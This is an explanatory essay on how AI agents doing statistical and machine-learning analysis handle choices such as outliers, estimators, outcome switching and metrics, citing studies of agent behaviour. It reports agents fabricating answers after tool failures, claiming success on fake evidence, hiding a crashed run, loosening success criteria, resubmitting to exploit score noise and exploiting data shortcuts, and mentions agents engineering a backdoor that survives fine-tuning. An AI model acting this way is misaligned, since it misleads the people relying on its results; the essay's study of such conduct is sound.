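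Evidence from human analysts suggests that blinding improves analysis plans. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, 61 teams preregistered an analysis and 59 designed theirs on altered data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often and on fewer points, probably because they had planned around the data's quirks. Both methods took about the same time. MacCoun and Perlmutter identify two obstacles to blinding. It can be hard to hide the result while keeping the features an analyst needs, and researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that may deprive them of a desirable finding. The second may matter less for an agent, since the principal can withhold the outcome.

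### Small choices that all lean one way

Choices that each seem immaterial under every test can together produce a misleading result. The tutoring estimate is 0.12, with a clustered standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.087. Converting marks to percentile ranks moved the estimate by only 0.002, or 0.03 standard errors. But nine changes of that size, all upward, would raise the estimate to 0.138 and lower the p-value to 0.049.

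If each choice were equally likely to push the estimate up or down, the shifts would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of about 0.006. The chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512. Shifts that consistently go the same way are therefore a warning sign, but they don't prove selection, because choices are often related. For example, one decision about how to code last year's marks may affect several later ones.

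The agent can test the combined effect of the small choices by switching them all to their alternatives at once and comparing the total shift with the cut-off. This is better than adding up the separate shifts, because choices can interact. A cut-off of a quarter of a standard error is now 0.0175, and the nine choices together move the estimate by slightly more, 0.018. The agent could also set a lower cut-off for individual choices, as the auditors do, to leave some room for choices it has not noticed.

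In their guidance on combining errors, the SEC staff also tell companies to consider each error separately before considering the total, and not to excuse one large error because another cancels it. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are misleading even when expenses are overstated by the same amount. Similarly, if one choice raises the tutoring estimate by 0.03 and another lowers it by 0.03, the agent still needs to tell the principal about both. The staff also warn companies not to assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial. The closest equivalent for an agent is picking an option because it improves the result, and the agent should disclose that however small the effect.

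The program that holds the reading scores can also run the joint test and report only whether the total exceeds the cut-off. If the total exceeds it, the agent can ask the principal about all nine choices in a single question, without either of them knowing which direction the choices shift the result.

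## Dropping data and changing the statistical method

In almost every analysis, an agent makes changes such as dropping outliers or incomplete records, narrowing the sample, switching to another estimator (the procedure that turns data into an estimate), adding or removing covariates, or computing the standard errors differently. The same change can be trivial in one study but determine the conclusion in another.

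Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, give a rough idea of how likely such changes are to affect a result. Their agents reanalysed 324 papers on natural experiments, which are events, such as a new state law, that affect only some firms. For a typical paper, they ran 192 defensible specifications and measured the share that supported the published claim, meaning the same sign and p below 0.10. The choice of estimator moved that share by 18 percentage points on average in the papers where it varied. Control variables moved it by 11 points, sample construction by 10 and the treatment of outliers by 7, while shuffling the options' labels at random moved it by only 2 to 4. The medians are much lower (8 points for estimators, 3 for outliers), so most of these changes have little effect, though a few have a large one.

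Medical findings may be less sensitive to analytical choices. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, varied those choices for 579 findings from a US cancer registry. Their agent flagged 55 (9.5%) as open to a major change. Experts reviewed ten of the 55 and decided that nine did not show a major change. Many registry findings are rates or averages, which probably require fewer analytical choices than causal claims do.

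### Outliers

An agent can remove or fix an outlier without asking a human if the value is impossible and the agent can show why. For example, an age may be entered as 430 when the paper form has 43. The agent should record any change it makes.

Whether to drop extreme but genuine values depends on the purpose of the analysis. Suppose an insurer has 99 claims of £1,000 and one of £500,000. The average claim is £5,990 with the large one and £1,000 without it. The insurer needs the first figure to set premiums, but the second is better for describing a typical customer. If the brief doesn't state the purpose, the agent should ask. If the purpose is clear and the extreme values are just a nuisance, the agent can run the analysis with and without them and report both results.

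Leaving outliers unchanged is also a choice, but a reviewer who checks only what an agent deleted would miss it. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) ran GPT-5.2 158 times on the task that Menkveld and colleagues had given to 164 human teams. When analysing market efficiency, 34% of the human teams trimmed or capped extreme values, and 24% left out trades around the market's opening or close. None of the AI runs did either. An agent should therefore state how it treated outliers, even when it left them unchanged.

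### Missing records

The agent can often calculate whether missing records could change the result. In a trial with 1,000 people per group and a yes/no outcome, ten missing answers in each group can shift the difference between the groups by at most two percentage points. If the effect is ten points, the agent can drop the incomplete records and report that it did. If more data is missing, it should run the analysis both without the incomplete records and with the missing values filled in. If the data could be missing for a reason related to the outcome, as with the absent pupils in the tutoring trial, it should also ask the principal.

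Some missing values are coded as numbers that look like real data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tried to reproduce a study based on international surveys, one of which used 999,996 to mark people who had not stated their household income. Neither the article nor its supplement explained how the researchers had handled that code or made three other choices about the sample. The agents guessed differently from run to run, and the sample size varied by up to about 1,000 respondents. The researchers' archived script showed how they had made all four choices, so an agent should look for such a script before asking a human.

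Records can also go missing before the analysis starts, when a database returns only part of what the agent requested. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that accept such faulty data without checking it and build an answer on it. When a visible fault persisted, agents that retried the call at most once fabricated an answer 20.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three times or more. Retrying may only be a sign that the agent had noticed the problem. A more direct safeguard is for the agent to compare the number of records it received with the number the source should hold, and to stop if they differ and it can't find out why.

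### Restricting the sample

Applying a sample definition given in the brief is routine, but a single character of code can change which records are included. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) reports 27 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, it used a strict inequality that excluded eyes exactly on an eligibility threshold. This removed 184 of 5,978 eyes without any error message. The harm was slight, because the median time to reach good vision was about two years with or without them. When the plan spelled out the criteria, nearly all runs got the right sample. An agent can make such errors visible by reporting how many records remain after each filter.

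A restriction is material if it changes the population the result describes. For example, limiting a study of firms to publicly listed ones leaves out most small businesses. The agent should ask before making that change, even if it barely affects the estimate.

### Selecting on something the treatment affected

One kind of data restriction looks like ordinary cleaning but can reverse a result. Suppose a lottery offers training to 500 of 1,000 unemployed people, and the agent has to estimate the effect on weekly wages. Only people with jobs have wages, so the agent drops everyone else.

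In the untrained group, 300 people find work at £500 a week. In the trained group, 300 people also find work at £500, and the training helps another 60 into jobs that pay £300. Nobody earns less because of the training. But the average wage among those with jobs is £500 in the untrained group and (300 × 500 + 60 × 300) / 360 = £467 in the trained group. The agent would conclude that training cuts wages by £33.

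The lottery had made the two groups comparable, but the filter undid this. It kept 60 low earners from the trained group and removed their counterparts in the untrained group, who had no job. A larger sample would not correct this bias, but it would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

There are two better analyses, and they answer different questions. If the agent keeps everyone in the analysis and counts the unemployed as earning nothing, average earnings are £300 without training and £336 with it, a gain of £36. If the principal wants the effect on the wages of people who would have found work without training, the agent can only give a range. Assuming that nobody is out of work because of the training, 60 of the 360 trained workers found work because of it, but the data do not show which 60. Leaving out the 60 lowest-paid gives an average wage of £500 and an effect of zero. Leaving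 out the 60 highest-paid gives £460 and an effect of −£40, so the true effect is between −£40 and zero.

An agent can catch the problem by checking whether the treatment could have changed the variable used in each filter. It can also compare the share of each group that the filter keeps, here 60% of the untrained and 72% of the trained. Equal shares would not prove the filter safe, since training might bring some people into work and push others out. The agent should not base its main result on a filter that the treatment could have affected, and if the brief demands one, it should stop and ask which effect the principal wants. Experienced researchers make this mistake too. In one published study that Gao and Xiao reassessed, a key subsample depended on a choice made after the treatment, and selecting it removed nearly all the treated observations from the later period.

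### Estimators and covariates

Changing the estimator is routine if the old and new estimators estimate the same quantity under the same assumptions, and then a line in the report is enough. The change is material if the assumptions differ and the data might violate one of them.

Two-way fixed effects, the standard regression for studying a law that states adopt at different times, relies partly on comparing states that have just adopted the law with states that already had it. These comparisons can mislead when the law's effect grows over time. Suppose a law raises some outcome by one point for every year it is in force, and one state adopts it in 2010 and another in 2015. Between 2014 and 2016, the outcome rises by two points in the first state and by one point in the second, which has had the law for only a year. An analysis that uses the first state as the comparison will find an effect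 of −1, although the law raised the outcome in both. Where effects may grow over time, the agent should replace the standard regression with an estimator that avoids such comparisons, and record the change. If the brief names the standard regression, the agent should raise the problem with the principal before seeing any results.

The replacements can give conflicting results, however. For one paper on a state law, Gao and Xiao's agents tried three newer estimators, all of which had passed a validity check. The claim held in 100% of the specifications with the first, 81% with the second and 2% with the third. A principal would have little basis for choosing among them, so the agent should run all three and report every result.

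In a randomized experiment, the agent can use the pre-treatment covariates listed in the brief. In observational data, where the choice of covariates matters more, it should run the analysis with and without any doubtful ones, and ask a human when a covariate changes the comparison itself, as playing position did in the red-card study. Covariates that the treatment may have affected cause the same problem as the wage filter. In another study that Gao and Xiao reassessed, leaving out covariates from after the policy change roughly halved the estimate.

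In the eye study, the researchers instructed the agent in their plan to leave the running count of injections out of the model and explained why. The agent often included it anyway. The hazard ratio for vision at the start of treatment measures how much faster eyes reached good vision for every five extra letters they could read on the chart at the start. It was between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of the eight runs that completed this task, compared with 1.43 in the published analysis. Including the count distorted the result far more than losing 184 eyes did. An agent that disagrees with an explicit instruction about covariates should say so and wait for an answer.

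### Standard errors below the level of treatment

As in the tutoring trial, an analysis that ignores how the treatment was assigned can make an inconclusive result look significant. Clustering the standard errors corrects this only if the clusters match the level at which the treatment was assigned.

Suppose five of ten states adopt a law that has no effect, and the agent has data on 1,000 firms in each state. The outcome is sales growth, scaled so that firms within a state have a standard deviation σₑ = 1. Each state also has its own good or bad luck, such as a drought, which shifts all its firms together with a standard deviation σᵤ = 0.1. The standard error of the difference between the two sets of states is

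√(2(σᵤ²/5 + σₑ²/5000)) = 0.066

Adding firms shrinks the second term but not the first, because each side still has only five droughts or booms. An analysis that treats all firms as independent divides both terms by 5,000 and gets 0.020. At the usual 5% threshold, it would find a significant effect of this useless law about 55% of the time.

Clustering by town barely helps, although it looks more careful. With 20 towns per state and 50 firms in each, the standard error rises only to about 0.024, and nearly half the tests still give a false positive. Towns in the same state share the same drought, so they are not independent either. The agent has to cluster by state, because that is the level where the law applies.

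With only ten states, even this gives about 9% false positives at the usual cut-off of 1.96, rather than the intended 5%. One remedy is *randomization inference*. The agent computes the difference for each of the 252 ways to pick five states out of ten, and the p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the real one. This method is valid if chance determined which states adopted the law. Another remedy is the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which builds thousands of artificial datasets by randomly flipping the sign of each state's deviations from the model.

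Many published results do not hold up after such corrections. Gao and Xiao's agents re-estimated 114 claims they had already reproduced, keeping each paper's specification but using a method of inference suited to its design. Afterwards, 81% of the claims still had the published sign and p below 0.10. The new inference was the main reason the rest did not.

Clustering standard errors at the level of treatment is a correction, so the agent can make it and record it. It is less clear whether the agent should choose between valid methods on its own. When models from two companies reassessed the same ten published studies, they reached different verdicts on four, and in three of those four they had used different methods of inference. The agent should therefore commit to a method before it sees an estimate. If several methods are defensible, it can name one as primary and report the others beside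 it.

The agent may overlook such problems unless the brief mentions them. In the eye study, it ignored clustering by patient, as the published analysis had, and never tested the survival model's main assumption. When the researchers asked for diagnostic checks, it did them in 17 of 18 runs.

### 150 agents with the same data

Gao and Xiao tested whether several agents could settle these choices among themselves. Their pilot used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each received every trade and best quote from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, about 7 billion rows. The agents worked in isolation because some agents in trial runs had found and copied the output of others. Each agent chose how to measure six properties of the market, such as trading volume and efficiency, and estimated the average yearly change in each. It then revised its report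 after comments from two AI reviewers, and again after reading the five top-rated reports.

For trading volume, the agents that counted dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. The fund's price rose over the decade, so fewer shares could represent more money. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance between agents. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so someone who saw only one agent's output would have had no sign that the result depended on this choice. For the quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, the choice between raw values and logarithms explained 88% of the variance. For the realized spread, another measure of trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14%.

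The choice of how to measure market efficiency looked even more like a coding detail. Many agents used autocorrelation, which indicates how well one price movement predicts the next and is close to zero in an efficient market. Some took its absolute value and others kept the sign. If autocorrelation goes from −0.10 to −0.05, the absolute value falls while the signed value rises. The median trend was +1.6% a year with absolute values and −0.6% with signed ones. An agent should treat such a choice as material, however short the line of code, because it changes what the number means.

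After AI peer review, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Reading the top-rated reports cut the spread by 80 to 99% within the families of measures that converged, mostly because the agents imitated what they read. For volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

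An agent also can't conclude that a choice doesn't matter just because other agents would make it the same way. When 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models repeated the first stage, 34 of them counted shares, so a principal who used only those models would hardly have known there was a choice. All 158 runs by Huang and colleagues used the same type of trend model, which only about a third of the human teams had chosen. That uniformity may even have been an improvement, because the humans' favourite method gives badly biased yearly trends when applied to daily data.

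### When the planned method will not run

The planned method sometimes fails because a model does not converge, a package is missing, or the program crashes. Agents then often substitute another method. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark in computational biology, has a failure category for using a method materially different from the one the instructions require. In *OmicsBench* (2026), another biology benchmark, substituting a different procedure accounted for 10 to 16% of the failures that the researchers grouped by cause. Of the 420 claims that Liu and colleagues' agent could not reproduce, 28 failed because it had approximated software it did not have.

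The agent should first find out why the method failed. A duplicated column or an empty category can stop a model from converging, in which case the data need correcting but the method can stay.

If the planned method fails, the fallback should estimate the same quantity. Suppose 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover, and the plan is to estimate the risk ratio, which is 1.5. The planned model, a log-binomial regression, fails to converge. The agent can try new starting values and record that it did, because this doesn't change the model. A Poisson regression with robust standard errors is a different model, but it is a reasonable fallback because it also estimates the risk ratio. A logistic regression will usually run too, but it gives an odds ratio, which here is (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. A reader who mistook that for a risk ratio would greatly overestimate the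 treatment's effect, so the agent should stop and ask a human before switching to logistic regression.

An agent may use a fallback method if the brief names it, or if the agent chooses it before seeing any results and it keeps the same estimand, the same sample and a valid method of inference. In either case, the fallback must also give the right answer on data where the answer is known. The agent should stop if these conditions aren't met, or if the fallback runs only after the agent has dropped records or covariates without a rule that allows it.

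The check matters even when the agent only changes software. In one run of the eye study, the agent used Python instead of R and split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. The model's concordance, which measures how often it ranks two eyes correctly, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Nothing in the output showed that the improvement was false, but comparing the row counts would have.

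The agent also needs a limit on repair attempts. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined coding agents and found that 82% carried on without making progress after a failed recovery. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fake evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that research agents may describe a method that, according to their logs, they never ran. A few retries help rule out a passing fault. After that, the agent should report the error message, what it tried, and the fallback it proposes. In the eye study, one script crashed, and the agent's summary presented the results of a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

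If the principal is away, the agent can set the step aside and finish work that does not depend on it. It can also prepare the fallback and test it on simulated data, so only the decision is left when the principal returns.

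## Changing the outcome or the definition of success

Changing the outcome changes the question being answered, whereas a fallback method may answer the principal's question less well. The report may look the same in either case. In the tutoring trial, the reading result is inconclusive and the maths result is clearly positive. An agent that replaced the reading test with the maths test could truthfully write "tutoring raised pupils' test scores", and the charity might pay for another year of tutoring that does little for reading.

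*Outcome switching* means replacing, adding or dropping the planned outcome or success criterion without saying so. If a principal requires sign-off for only one kind of change, it should probably be this one. Further analysis can't settle whether to make the change, and asking takes little effort because most studies have only one or two primary outcomes.

Switching outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If tutoring has no effect and the schools record ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 40%, the same as for ten subgroups. Each false positive is as likely to show harm as benefit, so the chance of at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Both figures are lower if the outcomes are correlated, as reading and maths scores usually are. Readers can reduce the 40% to about 5% by requiring p < 0.005 from each outcome, but they would only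 know to do this if the report says that there were ten.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Human researchers often switch outcomes, even in trials that had to register them in advance. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the outcomes specified before each trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsers of the CONSORT reporting guidelines. Under CONSORT, researchers may change an outcome if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

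Even by that standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. These counts don't show that the researchers were chasing significant results. An earlier systematic review, which the team cites, found eight studies of that question, and switching had favoured significant outcomes in half of the trials.

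The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) rejected all 31 of theirs. NEJM replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol, but this comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and NEJM also said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although articles routinely added unplanned ones. The *Annals* editors objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right, but CONSORT already allows researchers to change planned outcomes.

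Even an editor who is looking for a switched outcome can miss it. The plan for one hepatitis C trial was to report how many patients had no detectable virus at week 4, and NEJM insisted that the article did so. But the planned time point was four weeks after treatment ended, and the article reported results from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. Goldacre and colleagues treat each time point as a separate outcome, and an agent should do the same. They also added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and disclosed the change in their article.

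### How agents change what counts as success

An agent can change the definition of success in four ways.

1. *A new outcome variable.* The plan names reading scores and the agent reports maths scores.
2. *A substituted metric.* The agent keeps the goal but measures it differently, for example by counting the pupils who pass the reading test instead of averaging their scores.
3. *A dropped decision rule.* The agent reports the planned outcomes but doesn't apply, or never writes, a rule that turns them into a yes or a no.
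4. *A criterion moved after a bad result.* The charity needs an effect of at least 0.10, the estimate is 0.07, and the agent decides that 0.05 would have been enough.

Anyone who compares the report with the plan can spot a new outcome variable, but an automated reviewer may not make that comparison. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a research agent whose reviewer module checks that a paper is consistent, for example that its methods match its results, but not that the metric tests the stated objective. A paper whose stated goal was to save energy could therefore pass even if it measured only accuracy. A debate between two agents would not help if both accepted the wrong metric.

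Changing the metric can change which method wins. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex write software that uses a noisy transcript to detect which Quran verses someone has recited. The score, where lower is better, added up three kinds of error: naming the wrong verses, splitting the transcript wrongly between verses, and failing to reject recordings that contained no recitation. On recordings that the agents had not seen, Claude Code averaged 0.121 over three runs and Codex 0.251. But the test set had only two recordings without recitation, and one Codex run accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to that run's score. Without that component, Codex wins, with an average of 0.085 against Claude Code's 0.121. Either metric is defensible, and the researchers reported both, but an agent that chose between them after seeing the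 scores would in effect be choosing the winner.

Changing the criterion for success is tempting when a study fails. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days and $3,000 of model usage. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. Their papers presented negative results from small datasets as substantive findings, and the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both agents' papers. Giving up a target can be sensible, but readers need to know the original target to judge the remaining work.

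Agents sometimes stick to a criterion they have failed to meet. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, describes an agent that was extending a neural network that solves physics equations. The agent reported that its preregistered noise criterion was met "nowhere" and that the new version was up to 2.47 times worse on the reference problem. The evaluators still faulted it for finishing the paper instead of going back to try something else. That is a weakness, but it harms readers much less than quietly relaxing the criterion would.

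### Verdicts without a decision rule

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* provides the best evidence on dropped decision rules. Its agents reproduced a published study and also tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies, which Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. Claude Code and Codex each tested the hypothesis 20 times. In every run the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and gave a verdict. The researchers then repeated all 40 runs with a confirmatory prompt, which told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

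| Agent and prompt | Runs that concluded "support" | Estimates significantly in favour (average per run) | Plans with an explicit decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 26.0% | 8 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 5 of 20 | 24.7% | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its verdicts that were "support" rose from 10% to 90%. The paper attributes this mainly to missing rules. Among Claude Code runs whose plans had no explicit rule, at least ten of 12 concluded "support" under the confirmatory prompt, compared with two of nine under the neutral prompt.

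Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because the number of plans without one rose only from nine to 12. Even if all 12 of those runs concluded "support", at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. Some agents probably wrote a rule and then ignored it, since the number of conclusions that quoted a planned rule fell from ten to two. Others may have written an easier rule. Codex never wrote a rule under the neutral prompt and still rarely concluded "support", so a missing rule doesn't produce a favourable verdict by itself, but it makes one easier to reach when the agent has an incentive to do so.

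The same estimates can easily pass one rule and fail another. The study had six outcomes, such as support for state pensions and for housing. One of the stricter rules required at least four of the six effects to be negative and significant. If immigration had no effect and the outcomes were independent, this rule would give a false "support" about six times in a million. A rule that required only one such effect would do so 14% of the time. Real survey answers are correlated, which narrows the gap between the two rules.

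In three runs, Claude Code openly loosened the standard for success. In one, it added a rule after seeing the results, counting 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction as support. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because estimates from the same surveys tend to be correlated. In another, it favored a loose count over the primary test in its own plan, and in the third, it relied on a result with p = 0.10.

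The experiment covers one research question and two agents, and Claude Code was following an explicit instruction to select favourable results, but the fix still looks simple. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues), another version of the same paper, includes the standard instructions, which required the agents to carry out their design exactly as written and not to tune results. The plan had to specify 11 things, from the target population to the sensitivity analyses, but not a rule for reaching the verdict. A principal should put that rule in the brief. Otherwise, the agent should propose one and get it approved before it sees any results.

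### When a new metric is an improvement

Case studies published in 2026 by Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, suggest that it would be a mistake to require an agent to stop before every change of metric. Its researchers set teams of four to six Claude agents to work on alignment problems, usually for about 16 hours. The agents submitted their results to a leaderboard, which scored the results on an evaluation hidden from the agents.

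One team of agents had to give a language model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training. They saturated the metric almost immediately, so it could no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. The agents devised harder tests on their own initiative, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor survive random fine-tuning. The researchers judged this by far the most successful of the runs, and a rerun went similarly. If the agents had been required to stop at the first harder test, they might have sat idle for most of the 16 hours.

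In the other two case studies, some agents kept the official metric and exploited its noise. One agent was supposed to teach a model made-up concepts, but it decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row. In the other study, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, which a language model graded. They resubmitted the same text hoping for a lucky score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The researchers intervened and asked for real research, but the agents mostly stuck to their original instruction to maximise the score.

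Picking the best of many submissions inflates the score for the same reason as picking among outcomes. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical submissions will score 1.9 points too high on average. A rule to stop on metric changes would not have triggered here, because the agents hadn't changed the metric. The principal can deal with the noise by rescoring the winning submission several times and reporting the average of the new scores.

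A stop would also do nothing for an agent that never questions a bad metric. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, call this "metric fixation". At Amazon, they had an agent improve a system that sorts millions of books into clusters, sub-clusters and finer groups. The main score was

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 measure how similar the books in a cluster are at each of the three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise the score simply by allowing more clusters, since small clusters contain more similar books. At the deeper levels many clusters ended up with a single book, which made the hierarchy useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added criteria for genre purity and cluster size. None of the 15 runs, with over 150 experiments between them, met all three criteria, and the agent never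 asked whether the targets were compatible.

The engineers had locked the evaluation code so that the agent could not inflate its own score. This is a sensible precaution, but the agent can still be asked to criticise a metric it can't edit. Chandran and colleagues found that it helped somewhat to report several metrics, explain in the instructions why each one mattered, and have a person check the results between runs. They still consider the problem unsolved.

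Agents can look beyond their assigned target if they have the right information. In a related Amazon project, an agent noticed that the recommendation system covered only about 17% of the catalogue, and it built a fallback for the other books without being asked. It could do this because its instructions included statistics about the data. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI critic reviewed the agent's plan in every run, and each time its critique changed what the agent compared or how it measured results. In one study, the agent had planned to judge a method by how smooth its output looked. After the critique, it counted false alarms and misses on held-out data, which is much closer to what a user would care about.

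### Proposing a new metric while keeping the old one

A metric can guide the agent's work or decide whether the study succeeded, and only the second use needs a strict rule. The agents in the backdoor study needed a harder test to see which methods were worth pursuing. They did not need the authority to declare success on it. A workable rule lets the agent propose a new metric as long as it keeps the old one:

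1. The agent calculates the original metric until the end of the study and reports it first, even if it is saturated or disappointing.
2. It records the new metric, the reason for it, and which results it had already seen.
3. It also scores the baseline and the earlier candidates on the new metric, so that the comparison is fair.
4. It may use the new metric to guide its work at once, but the conclusion rests on the original metric unless the principal approves the change.
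5. It lists every metric it tried, including those it abandoned.

Suppose five backdoor methods all score between 98% and 100% on the agreed test, but on a harder test the best scores 75% and the next best 40% (the numbers are invented). The agent would report that all five passed the agreed test, so that test can't rank them. It would then report that one method did much better on a harder test, and disclose that the agent devised this test after seeing the first scores, so that the principal can judge how much weight to give the result.

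If the agent proposes a new metric before it has seen any results, the principal can adopt it as the criterion. Once the agent has seen results, the principal can still approve the metric, but approval doesn't remove the bias from choosing it after the fact, so a claim based on it needs fresh data. For the same reason, the agent has to list the metrics it abandoned. An agent that tries ten and reports only the old metric and the most flattering new one misleads the reader, even though it has followed most of the rule.

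*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of how removing a language model's refusals affects its other decisions, shows what such a report can look like. Its preregistered prediction was that the altered models would make fewer low-confidence decisions (confidence of 0.45 or less). Hardly any decisions fell that low in any of the models, so the test could reveal little. The study reports the prediction as not confirmed. It then gives the results for a cut-off of 0.60, states that this cut-off was chosen after seeing the data, and notes that one model moved in the opposite direction to the prediction.

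The same approach works for mistakes in the evaluation data. In the Quran study, both agents independently noticed that one training example probably had the wrong label. They declined to fit their code to it and listed it among the errors they could not fix. The researchers confirmed the mistake and corrected it after both experiments were over, so the published scores are still based on the version the agents used. If either agent had corrected the label itself, it would have changed the data used to score it, even though the correction was right.

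Under this rule, the agent has to stop only if it can no longer calculate the original metric, if the brief doesn't define success, or if the two metrics require different experiments and the budget covers only one of them.

The rule depends on the agent noticing that the metric is flawed, which the Amazon agent never did. The principal should therefore schedule a check of the metric, preferably after the first few results, and look at some of the output as well as the score. Anyone who opened the deeper clusters in the Amazon system would have seen that they contained single books.

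## Choice points in machine-learning experiments

Many machine-learning experiments compare two scores to test whether one way of building a model works better than another. Nearly every choice along the way can change one of those scores, and an agent can often rerun the experiment dozens of times in a day.

Suppose a company has 50,000 labelled customer emails. It asks an agent whether a new way of fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further on examples of the task) makes the model better at recognising complaints. The agent trains on some of the emails, compares versions on others, called the *validation set*, and measures the final accuracy on the held-out test set. It need not record choices that only affect speed, such as how to spread the work over several processors. That leaves ten choices, roughly in this order:

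| Choice | Default | When to ask the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and subsampling | Use small samples only for debugging, and record every filter | Before the final result leaves out a type of email or much of the data |
| Train and test split | Follow the brief and record the split | If the brief does not say whether the model will face new customers |
| Benchmark subset | Run all suitable benchmarks | If the budget covers only some of them |
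| Baselines | Tune the old and new methods equally | If the strongest baseline will not run or falls short of its published score |
| Random seeds | Run several, and report the mean and spread | Not needed |
| Checkpoint | Pick by validation score | If there is too little data for a validation set |
| Prompts and decoding settings | Settle them on validation data, then freeze them | If the wording defines what the study measures |
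| Judge model | Record the exact version and prompt | Before replacing the judge once scores are in |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the limit in the brief | Before stopping early with the goal unmet, or exceeding the limit |
| Runs reported | Report every run, including failures | Not needed |

### Data, splits and benchmarks

Subsampling saves time while the agent debugs its code, but it makes the final score noisier. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points if the agent measures it on 10,000 emails, and 1.3 points on 500. Filtering can also make the task easier. If the agent drops very short emails because they are hard to classify, both methods will score higher, and the experiment won't show how they handle short complaints.

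Suppose an agent is training a model to detect complaints in a company's customer emails, and many customers have written more than once. If the agent splits the emails at random, the same customers will appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising people who always complain. That score is fair if the company mostly hears from the same customers, but misleading if it wants to classify emails from new ones. The agent should ask the company which it needs, because only the company knows.

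Agents often choose methods that make their results look better than they are. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prediction tasks with a shortcut in the data. In one task, the rows came in groups, like several emails from one customer, and each group had its own offset that no feature could predict. An agent could work out the offset from the group's training rows, which gave an excellent score on the visible test set but failed on a hidden set of new groups. AI judges decided that the agents had exploited the shortcut in 82.5% of cases on this task and 57.1% across all three tasks.

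Calling this cheating seems a little harsh for the half of the runs whose instructions did not mention new groups. In the other half, the instructions included an explicit warning against such overlaps, but the overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In about a third of the runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the shortcut, it openly questioned the shortcut but still submitted the result. None of the agents had a real chance to ask, because their instructions told them never to pause for a human.

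The choice of benchmarks also affects what "better" means. If there are 20 public collections of complaints and the budget covers four, the principal should approve the selection before the agent has any scores.

### Baselines, seeds and checkpoints

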